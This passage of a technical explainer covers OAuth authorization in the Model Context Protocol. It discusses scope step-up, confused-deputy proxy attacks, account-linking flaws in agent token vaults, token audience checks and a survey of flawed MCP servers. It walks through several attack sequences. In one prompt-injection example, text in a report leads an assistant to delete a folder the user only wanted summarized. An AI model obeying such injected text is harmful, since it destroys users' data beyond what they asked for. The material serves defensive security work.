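| Dynamic client registration | None; the client registers itself | Nothing about who made the client | Many records based on the client's own claims |
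| Client ID Metadata Documents | The developer publishes one document | That the document's publisher controls a web address | Can't identify a program on the user's own computer |

The operator can use a client's web address to decide whether to accept the client. A company can accept only clients from domains it trusts, or refuse newly registered domains, while an open service can accept any client. But controlling a domain isn't evidence of honesty. An attacker can buy a plausible domain and publish a document with a familiar product name, much as the attackers in Wiz's investigation gave their applications names like "Adobe". The user then has to notice that the domain is wrong, if the consent screen displays it.

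The method is weakest for desktop applications. These usually receive the authorization code at "localhost", an address that points to the user's own computer, and a web document can't prove which program is listening there. A malicious program on the same computer can present the genuine application's identifier and collect the code, while the consent screen shows the user the correct name. The specification requires authorization servers to display the hostname of the redirect URI and recommends an extra warning if it is only localhost. But both programs use the same hostname, so displaying it won't help a user tell them apart. Carleton and Parecki acknowledge the risk and point out that dynamic registration has it too.

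Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration*, a client should use pre-registered details if it has them, otherwise a metadata document if the authorization server accepts one, and otherwise dynamic registration. It should ask the user for the details only if none of these options is available. The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecated dynamic registration, so new software should avoid it, although it still works. The protocol's maintainers have promised to keep deprecated features for at least twelve months, so it should remain available until at least late July 2027.

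The replacement, Client ID Metadata Documents, is still an IETF draft. When Carleton and Parecki proposed it in July 2025, the social network Bluesky was the only notable user. MCP has since had to follow the draft as it changes. Changes made to MCP since July 2026 include moving the required version of the draft from 00 to 03.

### One file server, two consent screens

The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, illustrates its rules with a server that uses the scopes files:read and files:write. A user connects an AI assistant to this server and asks for a summary of a report stored there:

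1. The assistant's client calls the server without a token. The server refuses with status 401, which means that the client needs authorization. The reply names the scope files:read and gives the address of a document about the server.
2. The client reads that document to find the authorization server. It then looks up the authorization server's details, confirms that it supports PKCE, and records its name.
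3. The client opens the user's browser with a request for files:read. The request also names the MCP server that will receive the token. The user logs in and clicks "Allow".
4. The browser returns with an authorization code. The client checks the issuer's name and exchanges the code for a token with the scope files:read.
5. The client repeats its call with the token, and the server returns the report.

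Later the user asks the assistant to correct a figure in the report. The client calls the tool that saves files, using the token it already has. The server accepts the token as valid but finds that it doesn't cover writing. It refuses again, this time with status 403. Simplified, the reply contains:

```
403 Forbidden
error="insufficient_scope"
scope="files:write"
```

The client adds the missing scope to those it has requested before:

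{files:read} ∪ {files:write} = {files:read, files:write}

The client then opens the browser again and requests both scopes. If the user approves, the client receives a token with both and retries the save. It should give up after a few failed attempts, so that a misconfigured server doesn't keep sending the user back to the browser.

MCP leaves the design of the consent screen to the authorization server, so the second screen may list both scopes or highlight the new one. Denniss's incremental authorization draft also left this choice to the server.

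In MCP, the request for access follows the model's choice of a tool, whereas in the scheduling application it followed the user's click on the mail feature. A user who has just asked for a correction will probably expect a request for write access, but a user who asked only for a summary will be surprised if the assistant tries to save a file. That surprise could be a useful warning, since the Android research found that people are more likely to refuse a request they don't expect. It only works if the user is present and reads the screen.

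The term "step-up" can also suggest more protection than MCP provides. When a bank asks a customer to log in again before a large payment, it is checking that the right person is present. WorkOS points out that MCP's version only widens a token's scopes and has no rule about how recent or how strong the user's login must be. Someone who logged in that morning may be able to approve write access with a single click.

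Some clients have been slow to support the flow. In the forum thread *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that Cursor displayed the error but offered no way to approve the missing scope except by logging out and starting again. This is only one report, but a server developer who expects such clients has a reason to request every scope at the first connection, and doing so loses the benefit of asking in stages.

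### When the server gives no hint

The file server told the client which scope to request. MCP recommends that servers do this but doesn't require it. If the first refusal names no scope, the client should request every scope listed in the scopes_supported field of the server's public document. If the list contains files:read, files:write, files:delete and admin, a user who wants a summary of one report sees a request for all four.

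The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns about an attacker who obtains a token with broad access to files, databases and administrative functions. The token has this access because the server listed every scope and the client requested them all. The attacker can use the most dangerous tools immediately, without triggering another consent screen. Revoking the token also disrupts everything the user does with the server, since one token covers all of it.

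The same document justifies the fallback on the grounds that MCP clients are general-purpose programs that usually lack information about the service behind a server, so they can't determine which scopes matter. Requesting all of them leaves the decision to the authorization server and the user, and avoids repeated prompts. This explanation first appeared in the November 2025 specification, and in the current guide it comes a few paragraphs after the warning.

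A client built for thousands of servers can't determine whether a scope named "records.sync" copies a contact list or overwrites a database, and often the user can't either. Even marking the unneeded permissions made no clear difference in the experiment by Harkous and colleagues, so letting the user decide adds little protection. An authorization server can grant fewer scopes than the client requested, but only if its operator has set rules for doing so.

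The server's developer is best placed to decide, and the specification relies on the developer to list in scopes_supported only the minimum scopes needed for basic functions. Clients can get the rest through step-up authorization. If the file server listed only files:read, a client that requested every listed scope would request exactly the right one, and the fallback would no longer conflict with the warning.

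The field's name misleadingly suggests a complete list. The security guide lists publishing all possible scopes first among its common mistakes, apparently because developers are likely to misread the field. Requiring servers to name a scope when they first refuse a request would avoid the problem, but existing servers would have to change.

Servers also have some freedom in how much to request at each later step. The security guide describes three approaches:

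- The minimum approach names only the scopes that the refused operation needs.
- The recommended approach adds related scopes that clients often use together with them.
- The extended approach also adds scopes that the server expects the client to need soon.

The extended approach is hard to reconcile with another item on the list of mistakes, bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts. It avoids that mistake only if the expected scopes are related to the current task, and a server that receives one call at a time may have little information about the task. Google's ban on "future-proofing" access is stricter.

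A client could choose scopes better if it knew in advance which ones each tool needed, but MCP has no standard way to announce this yet. According to the authorization group's charter, a working group on tool scopes was active in June 2026, and another was considering permissions more detailed than scopes. *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposes code for an official MCP software kit that would let developers attach scopes to each tool and check them before the tool runs.

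### Why clients keep their old scopes

Clients combine old and new scopes because developers found a fault in the November 2025 rules when they tried to use them. Those rules recommended that a server's refusal list both the missing scopes and the relevant scopes the client already had, so that the client could request everything listed. This worked only if servers followed the recommendation.

In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Ahmet Soormally, an engineer at the software company WunderGraph, describes testing a server that named only the missing scope. A sample client from MCP's official TypeScript kit first received a token with employees:read, looked up some employees, and then tried to update a record. The server required employees:write, and the client requested only that scope, so its new token allowed writing but not reading. When the next read failed, the client requested employees:read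 again and lost write permission. The browser reopened in an endless loop.

Soormally argued that the server should report only the scopes an operation needs, because the older OAuth standard for bearer tokens defines the scope field that way. Listing the client's existing scopes as well would force every server to check what each client already held. Only the client has a full record of the scopes it has collected, so the client should add the new ones to that set. The July 2026 specification adopted this division of work.

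It ended the loop, but it also means that the list of scopes can only grow. If S is the set of scopes the client has requested so far and C is the set named in the latest refusal, the next request is:

S_new = S ∪ C

Each step-up requests the union of the old and new scopes, so no sequence of step-ups can remove a scope. Suppose an agent uses files:read to summarize a folder every morning. One afternoon, the user asks it to clear out duplicate files and approves files:delete. The next morning's summary needs only files:read, but the agent's token can still delete files. Months later, the model could delete files by mistake, or a thief could delete them with a stolen token, even though only the one cleanup required files:delete.

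The specification is also inconsistent about which earlier scopes a client should include when it requests new ones. One passage has the client add new scopes to those the user previously granted, but the step-up procedure adds them to those the client previously requested. The two differ whenever a user refuses a scope. If a user approved files:read but refused files:delete, a client that followed the procedure literally would request files:delete again at the next step-up, even if it needed to add only files:write. The security guide advises clients to remember recent failures so that they don't keep asking for denied scopes, and a careful developer would apply that advice here by leaving out files:delete.

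An MCP client can give up access. OAuth allows it to request a narrower access token when it refreshes its current one, and the security guide recommends that servers accept tokens with reduced scopes. A client could also keep a separate token for deleting files and discard it when the job is done. But developers decide whether to take these steps, and they have little reason to, as with Google's merged permissions.

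If scopes were removed automatically, the user would have to approve a scope again each time the agent needed it. That would be a nuisance for files:read, which the agent uses every morning, but only a minor inconvenience for files:delete, which it uses perhaps twice a year. A rule that dropped dangerous scopes after a period of disuse would remove files:delete and keep files:read.

### Who may ask for lasting access

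MCP's early rules barely covered how clients should obtain refresh tokens, and many clients went without them. Dawson (2026) reported in *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance* that major clients, including Claude, Cursor and VS Code, were not explicitly requesting them because they had no way to determine whether an authorization server required a request. Some authorization servers issue a refresh token only if the client requests the offline_access scope, which comes from OpenID Connect. Others may issue one without that request. Without a refresh token, users had to log in again whenever the access token expired.

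The July 2026 version settled who does what:

- A client that wants refresh tokens should declare in its metadata that it can use them, and must keep them confidential.
- It may add offline_access to its request if the authorization server advertises that scope.
- It must not assume that it will receive a refresh token, because the authorization server decides.
- An MCP server should not include offline_access in its refusals or in scopes_supported.

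The last rule follows because a scope in a refusal specifies what a token must cover for the call to succeed. Reading a file requires files:read, but it doesn't require lasting access. Lasting access benefits the client, so the client should request it from the authorization server.

The rule also keeps clients from requesting lasting access by default. Clients that get no hint request everything in scopes_supported, so if a server listed offline_access there, they would all request lasting access, including clients that the user needed for a single question and clients that couldn't store a refresh token safely.

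Dawson acknowledges that a client's declaration is only its own claim, so a malicious client can make it too. Authorization servers can apply further checks, such as accepting only known domains, before issuing a refresh token.

Authorization servers must also rotate refresh tokens for public clients, which include most desktop assistants. The Model Context Protocol (2026) security rules recommend short-lived access tokens but let each authorization server decide how long a grant lasts, so grant lifetimes vary as much for agents as for ordinary applications.

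A newer proposal would let clients use less of their access at a time. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope* (Parecki, 2026), a draft dated 24 July, adds a field that indicates when a client's refresh token covers more scopes than its current access token. The morning agent could then work with an access token for files:read and obtain one for files:delete only when a task required it. A thief who stole the files:read token could read files but not delete them. However, the client would obtain the files:delete token without a new consent screen, so the user would not see when the agent gained the power to delete.

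## How can an MCP server be led to act for the wrong party?

Many MCP servers hold access to outside services for multiple users and use it when a client sends a request. If a server doesn't check which clients a user has approved, an attacker's client may get the server to use that user's access. Security engineers call such a server a confused deputy, meaning a program that holds authority from one party and is led by another to use it.

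### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988) by Norm Hardy, who described an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and Tymshare gave it permission to save them in a system directory that also held the billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

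The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there. Hardy considered having the compiler check the file names that customers supplied, but found no good rule. Customers had legitimate reasons to send output to other directories, the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever Tymshare added another. The code that wrote the output had been correct at first, but it became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler extra permission for a different job.

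Hardy concluded that the compiler was confused because it ran "with authority stemming from two sources". It was supposed to use the customer's authority for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but the operating system gave it no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between the two, then found that some programs needed more than two.

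Hardy preferred a design based on capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer without access to the billing file could not provide a capability for it, even if they knew its name.

### One consent for every client

An MCP proxy server connects AI applications to an outside service that has its own OAuth system. Suppose a company runs a proxy for a calendar service. The proxy acts as an authorization server for the AI applications and issues its own tokens to them. It is also an ordinary client of the calendar service, with one identifier that the company registered in advance.

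Companies build proxies largely because most authorization servers don't accept clients that weren't registered in advance. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of 660 authorization server endpoints, about 4%, supported dynamic client registration. The proxy accepts new clients itself, so the calendar service doesn't have to.

The security guide published by the Model Context Protocol lists four conditions that together make such a proxy a confused deputy:

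- The proxy uses one client identifier at the outside service, whichever AI application is asking.
- Any client can register with the proxy automatically.
- The outside service remembers, through a cookie in the user's browser, that the user has approved the proxy, and it skips the consent screen next time.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each client before sending the browser on to the outside service.

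The guide describes how an attacker can exploit this combination. In the calendar example, it works as follows:

1. The user connects an AI assistant through the proxy. The calendar service asks whether the proxy may have access, the user agrees, and the service stores its cookie.
2. An attacker registers a client with the proxy, giving a redirect URI that the attacker controls, and gets the user to open a link that starts an authorization request for this client.
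3. The request reaches the calendar service under the proxy's usual identifier. The service finds its cookie and doesn't show a consent screen.
4. The proxy obtains a calendar token, then issues an authorization code of its own and sends it to the attacker's redirect URI.
5. The attacker exchanges that code for a token at the proxy and can use the proxy's tools as if they were the user.

The proxy keeps the calendar token rather than giving it to the attacker, but uses it whenever the attacker's client makes a request, much as the compiler used its own permission to carry out the customer's request. The redirect URI check and PKCE don't help, for the same reasons as in consent phishing. Unlike a victim of consent phishing, who sees a consent screen, the victim here may see nothing after clicking the link.

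The calendar service records that the user has allowed the proxy, but the user decided to allow only one assistant. Every client appears to the service as the proxy, so the service applies the same record to all of them.

Removing any one of the four conditions interrupts this sequence, although the protection varies:

| Change | Effect on the attack |
| --- | --- |
| Each client has its own identifier at the calendar service | The service treats the attacker's client as new and asks the user about it |
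| Strangers can't register with the proxy | The attacker has no client there to receive the code |
| The calendar service asks every time | The user sees a consent screen, but it names the proxy |
| The proxy asks about each client | The user sees the attacker's client named before the request goes any further |

Asking for consent every time is the weakest of these changes, because the user has already approved the proxy once and may assume that a new request means the connection has expired.

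The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has deprecated dynamic registration, but according to its documentation, the attack still applies to proxy servers. A proxy that accepts Client ID Metadata Documents from any web address still needs to ask the user for consent.

The problem predates MCP and also affects other systems. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni et al., 2026) calls it "shared consent" and describes it for any broker, a program that obtains access from authorization servers for several clients. It can arise whether the broker communicates with those clients through OAuth or another method. The paper's account draws on research into brokers for website logins.

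### Asking about each client separately

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a proxy with a shared identifier to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before contacting the outside service. In the calendar example, the proxy would first show its own page asking whether the user wants to let this particular assistant reach the calendar. The browser would go on to the calendar service only after the user agreed.

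A consent page alone isn't enough. The Model Context Protocol guide sets out several further requirements, each of which closes a different gap:

| What the proxy must do | What this restores |
| --- | --- |
| Record which clients each user has approved, and check the record first | Consent to one client no longer covers another |
| Show the client's name, the outside scopes it wants and its redirect URI | The user can see who is asking, for what, and where the code will go |
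| Accept only the exact redirect URI that the client registered | Nobody can divert an approved client's code to a new address |
| Tie the approval to the browser that completes the request | The person who approved the client is the person whose account it reaches |
| Stop other websites from embedding the page or submitting it | A click on "Allow" is the user's own |

The link between the approval and the browser matters because the request needs consent at two companies. Obsidian Security found that an attacker could approve the proxy's page in their own browser and then have the victim complete only the calendar service's consent step. The proxy would then have a record of the attacker's approval, not the victim's.

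To prevent this, the proxy generates a random value after the user approves, stores it in that user's browser session and checks it when the browser returns from the outside service. If the proxy stored the value before the user approved, an attacker could skip the approval page. The value should work only once and expire quickly, for example after ten minutes.

Obsidian also found that an attacker who had already taken over another part of the operator's website could get around this check by using that part to plant a cookie in the victim's browser. The guide therefore requires the names of consent cookies to start with a special prefix, which makes browsers accept them only from the exact site that uses them.

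Würtele and colleagues allow brokers to choose between showing their own consent page and registering every client separately at every outside service. Separate registrations let the outside service tell the clients apart, and the user sees at most one consent screen per request. But 30 clients and 40 services would require 1,200 registrations, compared with 40 if the broker registers once at each service. A broker that shows its own consent page avoids that work, but the user may see two screens. Neither method requires changes to the outside service, so a proxy's operator can fix the problem alone.

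The draft also lets applications under the same administrative control share one consent. A company's phone and desktop applications, for example, wouldn't need separate approvals. This reduces the number of prompts, provided the broker can reliably identify which applications belong together.

Per-client consent returns the decision to the user, who can still approve a malicious client. An attacker can register a client under a familiar name and hope the user approves it, which is ordinary consent phishing. Obsidian found that some proxies made this easier by showing generic consent pages that left out the client's name or redirect URI. A user who has just clicked a link and sees only "Allow access?" has almost no information for judging the request.

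### Square and other servers that Obsidian tested

Obsidian Security found flaws of this kind in MCP servers run by several well-known organizations. It reported them in July and August 2025, and the organizations fixed them in late September. In each case, one click on a malicious link could give an attacker the victim's access. Obsidian doesn't report that criminals had used the flaws.

Obsidian describes one server, without naming its operator, that had no consent page. The service behind it treated the server as a trusted client and didn't show one either, so users never saw a request to approve a new client.

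The payments company Square had a consent page on its MCP server, but an attacker could get past it by approving it in their own browser. Anyone who had authorized the server was vulnerable. Through the server's tools, an attacker could have seen a merchant's profile, transaction history and bank account details.

Square's first fix restricted the redirect URIs that new clients could register, but existing clients kept theirs, and the attack still worked through them. Microsoft and Google had similarly left old grants in place when they tightened their consent rules. A registration, like a grant, is a stored permission, so an operator who changes the rules for new clients has to review existing clients too. Someone else had reported the Square flaw before Obsidian did, which suggests that it wasn't especially hard to find.

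The MCP specification gained explicit guidance on these risks on 25 November 2025, two months after the fixes. Obsidian recommends that proxies also limit redirect URIs to trusted patterns, such as the addresses of known applications. This works because the attacker needs somewhere to receive the code, but it brings back some of the advance approval that MCP was meant to avoid.

Obsidian expects the proxies to become less common as services build MCP support into their own products and accept Client ID Metadata Documents. When it published its findings, only 3 of the 78 MCP authorization servers it tested accepted the documents.

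### Connecting the victim's account to the attacker's

A related mistake can occur when an agent platform connects a user's account at another service to their account on the platform. Luo, Wang and colleagues studied this step, which they call account linking, in ordinary applications, automation platforms and services for building AI agents (*Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems*, 2026).

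Many agent developers don't want to handle OAuth themselves, so they use a token vault, a service that obtains and stores tokens for them. When an agent needs to read a user's Dropbox files, it gives the vault a connection identifier, and the vault either supplies the token or makes the call itself. Because the identifier isn't secret, the vault must track which user each connection belongs to, which tenant (the developer or company whose agent may use it) and which connector (the outside service). If it loses track of any of these, it can give access to the wrong party.

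In the most common flaw, an attacker starts connecting Dropbox to their own account on the platform but gets a victim to finish the process. The victim's browser is logged in to the victim's Dropbox, so Dropbox issues a code for the victim's files. The platform then attaches that access to the attacker's account, because the attacker started the request. If the victim has approved the platform before, Dropbox may not show a consent screen.

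PKCE doesn't stop this either, because it ties the authorization request to the later token request, and in this attack both belong to the same exchange. The platform has to separately check that the same user started and finished the connection.

Luo and colleagues found 40 vendors susceptible to this attack. They also built a scanner for Android apps and tested it on 27 with confirmed account linking. It correctly flagged 20 as vulnerable and missed three, so 23 of the 27 had the flaw. These apps probably weren't a representative sample, but the result suggests that the mistake is easy to make. The team's earlier conference talk, *Back to the Future*, had listed five vulnerable cases. The later study searched more widely, so the increase doesn't show that the problem was spreading.

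Eight token vault providers also had a weakness that let one tenant attack another. Developers can add their own connectors to these services. An attacker could become a tenant, add a malicious connector and use it to make the vault misidentify the service that had issued an authorization code. The vault would then send the attacker's connector a code that Dropbox had issued. A company could be exposed even if it allowed no outside connectors, because it shared the vault with the attacker.

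Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running AI agents, had both problems and has fixed them. To check the user, it now ends the process by sending the browser back to the agent's own application, where the user is logged in, and confirms that the same person started the request. To keep connectors separate, it gives each one a unique redirect URI and checks that the code comes back to the correct URI. Microsoft and Arcade.dev, which makes tools for agents, have also adopted countermeasures. The researchers received $35,850 in rewards for their reports.

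In two Microsoft cases from the earlier talk, an attacker could change the final address in the extra trip back to the application and receive the code there. Platforms therefore have to match that address exactly, as authorization servers do with redirect URIs.

Agents used inside a chat application pose another difficulty, because a browser can open the application but often can't return to the conversation with the agent. Microsoft's Copilot Studio handles this by giving the user a PIN to copy into the chat. This is less convenient and relies on users not sending the PIN to anyone who asks for it.

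Würtele and colleagues, including two members of Luo's team, have put both requirements into a draft update to the IETF's security guidance. Under the draft, a client must ensure that the same user starts and completes a request, and must give each connection context a distinct redirect URI unless certain other protections are in place. The OAuth working group had taken up the draft by December 2025, and a later revision added the shared-consent problem to the two attacks from the account-linking study.

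MCP servers can make a similar mistake after login. MCP keeps no session between requests, so a server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping cart, gives the client an identifier, which the client sends back with each call. If the server acts on the identifier without checking who owns the cart, anyone who learns or guesses the identifier can change someone else's order. The Model Context Protocol guide tells servers to store such data under the user's identity, taken from the verified token, and to reject the identifier if anyone else sends it.

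### A valid token for a different service

Tokens can also reach the wrong server. Suppose that a company has one authorization server and two MCP servers, one for notes and one for payroll. An employee's AI assistant holds a token whose contents, simplified, are:

```
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "sub": "employee-58",
  "aud": "notes.example",
  "scope": "read",
  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

The fields name the authorization server that issued the token, the user, the audience, the scope and the time at which the token expires. The audience is the service that should accept the token, in this case the notes server. If someone presents this token to both servers, they get the same answer to every question except the last:

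| Question | Notes server | Payroll server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the company's authorization server sign the token? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it still within its lifetime? | Yes | Yes |
| Does its scope allow reading? | Yes | Yes |
| Is this server the audience? | Yes | No |

The first two answers establish that the token is valid, but only the audience shows whether the authorization server issued it for this service. A payroll server that skipped this check would accept a token issued for the notes server, so anyone who broke into the notes server could collect employees' tokens and use them to read salary records. MCP servers must reject tokens that don't name them as the audience, unless they can verify in another way that they are the intended recipient. They need another way because some access tokens are random strings, which a server can't read without help from the authorization server.

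Token passthrough adds a second error to this one. The MCP server accepts a token that the authorization server issued for another service, then forwards it to that service. This is the easiest way for a developer to connect an existing service to MCP, since the server doesn't have to obtain or store tokens. MCP forbids it, and the security guide gives several reasons.

An MCP server that passes tokens through lets clients bypass its controls. Suppose an MCP server for a calendar limits each assistant to 100 requests an hour. If the assistant's token also works at the calendar service, the assistant, or anyone who steals the token, can call that service directly and avoid the limit. Direct calls also bypass the server's checks on the content of requests and its monitoring for unusual activity.

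Logs become misleading too. The MCP server may not be able to read a token meant for another service, so it can't tell which client is calling. The calendar service may record the request under the identity in the token, with no sign that it came through the MCP server. After a theft, investigators would have trouble tracing which program requested the data and by what route.

If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can also use it to access the others. A server that only relays requests today may need its own controls later, and these are easier to add if it has used separate tokens from the start.

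Some MCP servers do use passthrough. The unnamed server in Obsidian's report gave clients a token that contained the user's name and access key for the service behind it, so an attacker who obtained the token could bypass the MCP server. *Token Audience Validation and Security Compliance*, a design document for an MCP server that connects agents to the file-sharing software Nextcloud, lists passthrough as the server's default mode. It proposes removing every passthrough path and having the server exchange tokens instead.

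### A separate token for each service

An authorization server has to know where the client will use a token to put the right audience in it. Resource indicators, an OAuth extension that the IETF published as RFC 8707, let the client specify this by adding a parameter called resource, which contains the address of the service. *OAuth Resource Indicators* (Campbell, 2020) gives practical reasons for this as well as security ones. Services need different data in their tokens, and the authorization server has to know which service will decrypt a token to encrypt it for that service.

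MCP clients must send the resource parameter both when they ask the user for authorization and when they exchange the code for a token, even if the authorization server doesn't support it. A server that ignores the parameter may issue a token without the right audience, and the client has no standard way to notice. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) proposes that the authorization server name the resource in its reply, so that the client can confirm that the token is for the service it intended.

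An audience also protects a credential only if it identifies one party unambiguously. A draft by Würtele and colleagues describes an attack on clients that prove their identity to authorization servers with signed statements. Some clients address these statements to the server's token endpoint, the web address where they collect tokens. A malicious authorization server can list an honest server's token endpoint as its own. The client then sends the malicious server a statement addressed to the honest one, and the attacker can use it to impersonate the client there. The draft's preferred remedy is for clients to use the authorization server's verified issuer identifier as the only audience.

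With audiences in place, an MCP server that relies on an outside service needs two tokens for each user:

| | Token from the AI assistant | Token for the calendar service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issued by | The MCP server's authorization server | The calendar service's authorization server |
| Audience | The MCP server | The calendar service |
| Held by | The assistant | The MCP server |
| What a thief can reach | The MCP server's tools, within its limits | The calendar, within the token's scopes |

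The MCP server can obtain the calendar token by sending the user through the calendar service's own consent screen, as the proxy did. Within one organization, or between organizations that have agreed to trust each other's tokens, it can often use token exchange, an IETF standard (RFC 8693) that doesn't require the user to approve anything again. The MCP server sends the assistant's token to an authorization server and requests a new one for the calendar service. The authorization server can check whether this MCP server may act for this user, reduce the scopes and set the new token's audience. It can also record in the token that the MCP server is acting on the user's behalf, which keeps the calendar service's logs accurate.

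Token exchange depends on careful checking of the original token. The automation tool n8n uses it to let users log in with a business partner's signed token. WorkOS describes a 2026 flaw in which n8n checked that a trusted key had signed the token but not that the key belonged to the issuer named in it. With several trusted partners, n8n could have accepted one partner's token as another's. A server therefore has to check who issued a token as well as whom it is for.

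With separate tokens, the MCP server stores credentials for all its users, which makes it a more attractive target. The thieves who broke into Drift took tokens for hundreds of companies' customer records from such a store. The ban on passthrough has also pushed some developers toward the proxy design that Obsidian found easy to get wrong. A proxy that uses separate tokens with the correct audiences can still give an attacker access, because a token's audience identifies the service that should accept it, not the client that should receive it. The proxy therefore needs both an audience check on every token and the user's consent for every client.

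### When every check passes

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a folder of reports. The assistant's token names the file server as its audience and covers files:read and files:delete, because the user approved deletion for a cleanup last month. In an attack known as prompt injection, text in one of the reports leads the assistant to request the folder's deletion. The file server receives a valid token with the right audience and a sufficient scope from a client the user approved, so it deletes the folder.

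An audience check couldn't have prevented this, because the authorization server issued the token correctly and the assistant sent it to the right place. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the authorization server's job as answering "who is this and what were they granted". The MCP server also checks the audience, the scopes and local policy. None of this information shows that the user wanted a summary. A token with only files:read would have saved the folder, so AuthZed's *MCP and OAuth 2.1*, a guide from a company that sells authorization software, goes slightly too far when it says that a token "cannot constrain what an authenticated agent does with its access". But the same token couldn't have stopped the assistant from reading reports that had nothing to do with the user's request.

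The assistant is now in the position of Hardy's compiler. It holds the user's authority and takes direction from both the user's request and the text it reads. Its call to the file server doesn't show which of them prompted the deletion. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from the code-scanning company Semgrep, makes the same comparison. It predicts that agents will create confused deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends Hardy's solution, capabilities.

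Google Drive's per-file scope works somewhat like a capability, because picking a file both identifies it and gives the application access to it. An assistant with access only to the reports the user picked couldn't delete anything else. This suits tasks where the user knows in advance which files the agent will need. It is harder to apply when the user asks the agent to find the relevant files, because the agent must be able to search before the user knows which files to pick.

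## How well do deployed MCP servers protect users' consent?

Many deployed MCP servers protect users' consent poorly. In the largest survey of live MCP servers, two in five let anyone use their tools without logging in. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. Those 119 were an unusual group, so that result doesn't extend to all MCP servers.

### Two in five without a login

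Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, started with two search engines that index machines connected to the internet. These gave 28,715 possible servers. The researchers sent each one MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply:

| How the server controls access | Servers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
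| No login | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A server without a login isn't necessarily dangerous. One that only provides weather forecasts has no private data to protect. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random sample of the open servers and found mostly tests and demonstrations. But one let anyone look up more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database, including names, phone numbers and addresses. The company had left out the login by mistake.

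Fixed keys don't involve a consent screen, so fewer than a third of the servers could ask a user for consent through OAuth.

The search engines may also miss servers on private networks or behind content delivery networks, which stand between a website and its visitors. Many servers may be behind a content delivery network. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found that 65 of 76 reachable servers from two public directories were on the network of Cloudflare, which runs such a service. However, 56 of the 76 came from a single hosting platform, so that share may not be typical either.

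### Nine kinds of flaw

To test a server's OAuth process, Zhou and colleagues needed a client registered with it. Registering by hand with thousands of servers was impractical, so they tested only servers that advertised dynamic client registration:

| Reason for leaving servers out | Removed | Remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting group: servers using OAuth | — | 2,428 |
| Didn't advertise dynamic registration | 1,310 | 1,118 |
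| Duplicates of other servers | 387 | 731 |
| Needed no login after all | 32 | 699 |
| Couldn't be tested | 573 | 126 |
| Returned a result without any action by the user | 7 | 119 |

Of the 573 servers that couldn't be tested, 316 had strict company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run, and 50 didn't support the registration they advertised.

The researchers used a partly automated tool on the remaining 119 and checked its warnings by hand. They confirmed 325 flaws of nine kinds:

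| Flaw | Servers, of 119 |
| --- | --- |
| Accepts any redirect URI when a stranger registers a client | 114 |
| Accepts requests with missing or weakened PKCE | 81 |
| Doesn't show the user the redirect URI | 72 |
| Doesn't hold a client to the redirect URI it registered | 28 |
| Accepts a client identifier that nobody registered | 12 |
| Uses PKCE with the AI application but not with the outside service | 12 |
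| Trusts a return address that someone could have altered on the way | 7 |
| Accepts the same authorization code twice | 6 |
| Works with a missing or predictable state value | 3 |

The rows add up to 335, and the study doesn't explain the difference of ten.

Some of these flaws are plain mistakes. For example, 28 servers didn't enforce OAuth's exact-match rule for redirect URIs, and 15 of those accepted a completely different domain. On such a server, the consent screen can show a genuine client's name while the authorization code goes to an attacker.

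The PKCE result is harder to interpret because a well-built client always uses PKCE, and a server that doesn't require it may still check it when the client sends it. In one of the study's cases, a server had weak PKCE and loose redirect checks, and the researchers treated both as necessary for the attack. But the attacker wrote the whole request, so stricter PKCE alone would probably not have prevented the attack.

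### How far the 119 servers represent the rest

The 119 servers make up about 5% of the survey's OAuth servers and 1.5% of all its servers. They all let strangers register, so it isn't surprising that nearly all accepted a stranger's redirect URI. The selection also excluded hundreds of servers with strict company controls, and those servers may be better protected.

Of all OAuth servers, 46% advertised dynamic registration. Zhou and colleagues note that all 1,118 servers in their intermediate group advertised it, and suggest that developers often choose it by default. The 46% figure is more useful because they had selected the intermediate group for that feature.

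The tests also took place before the July 2026 specification, which deprecated dynamic registration, so they don't cover servers built to the new rules.

Even so, the selection doesn't fully explain the results. Leaving registration aside, 102 of the 119 servers had weak PKCE, hid the redirect URI, or both, and open registration doesn't require either flaw.

### Is accepting any redirect URI a flaw?

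Zhou and colleagues count open registration as a security flaw. Of the nine entries they obtained in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, seven were for this problem. But open registration was meant to admit clients that the server had never seen. An early draft of the registration standard, edited by Richer, recommended accepting first requests without authentication, though it also let servers restrict registration to parties they had already authorized. The final standard, RFC Editor's *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Protocol*, distinguishes open from protected registration.

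With open registration, a matching redirect URI only confirms that the code will go to the address the stranger chose.

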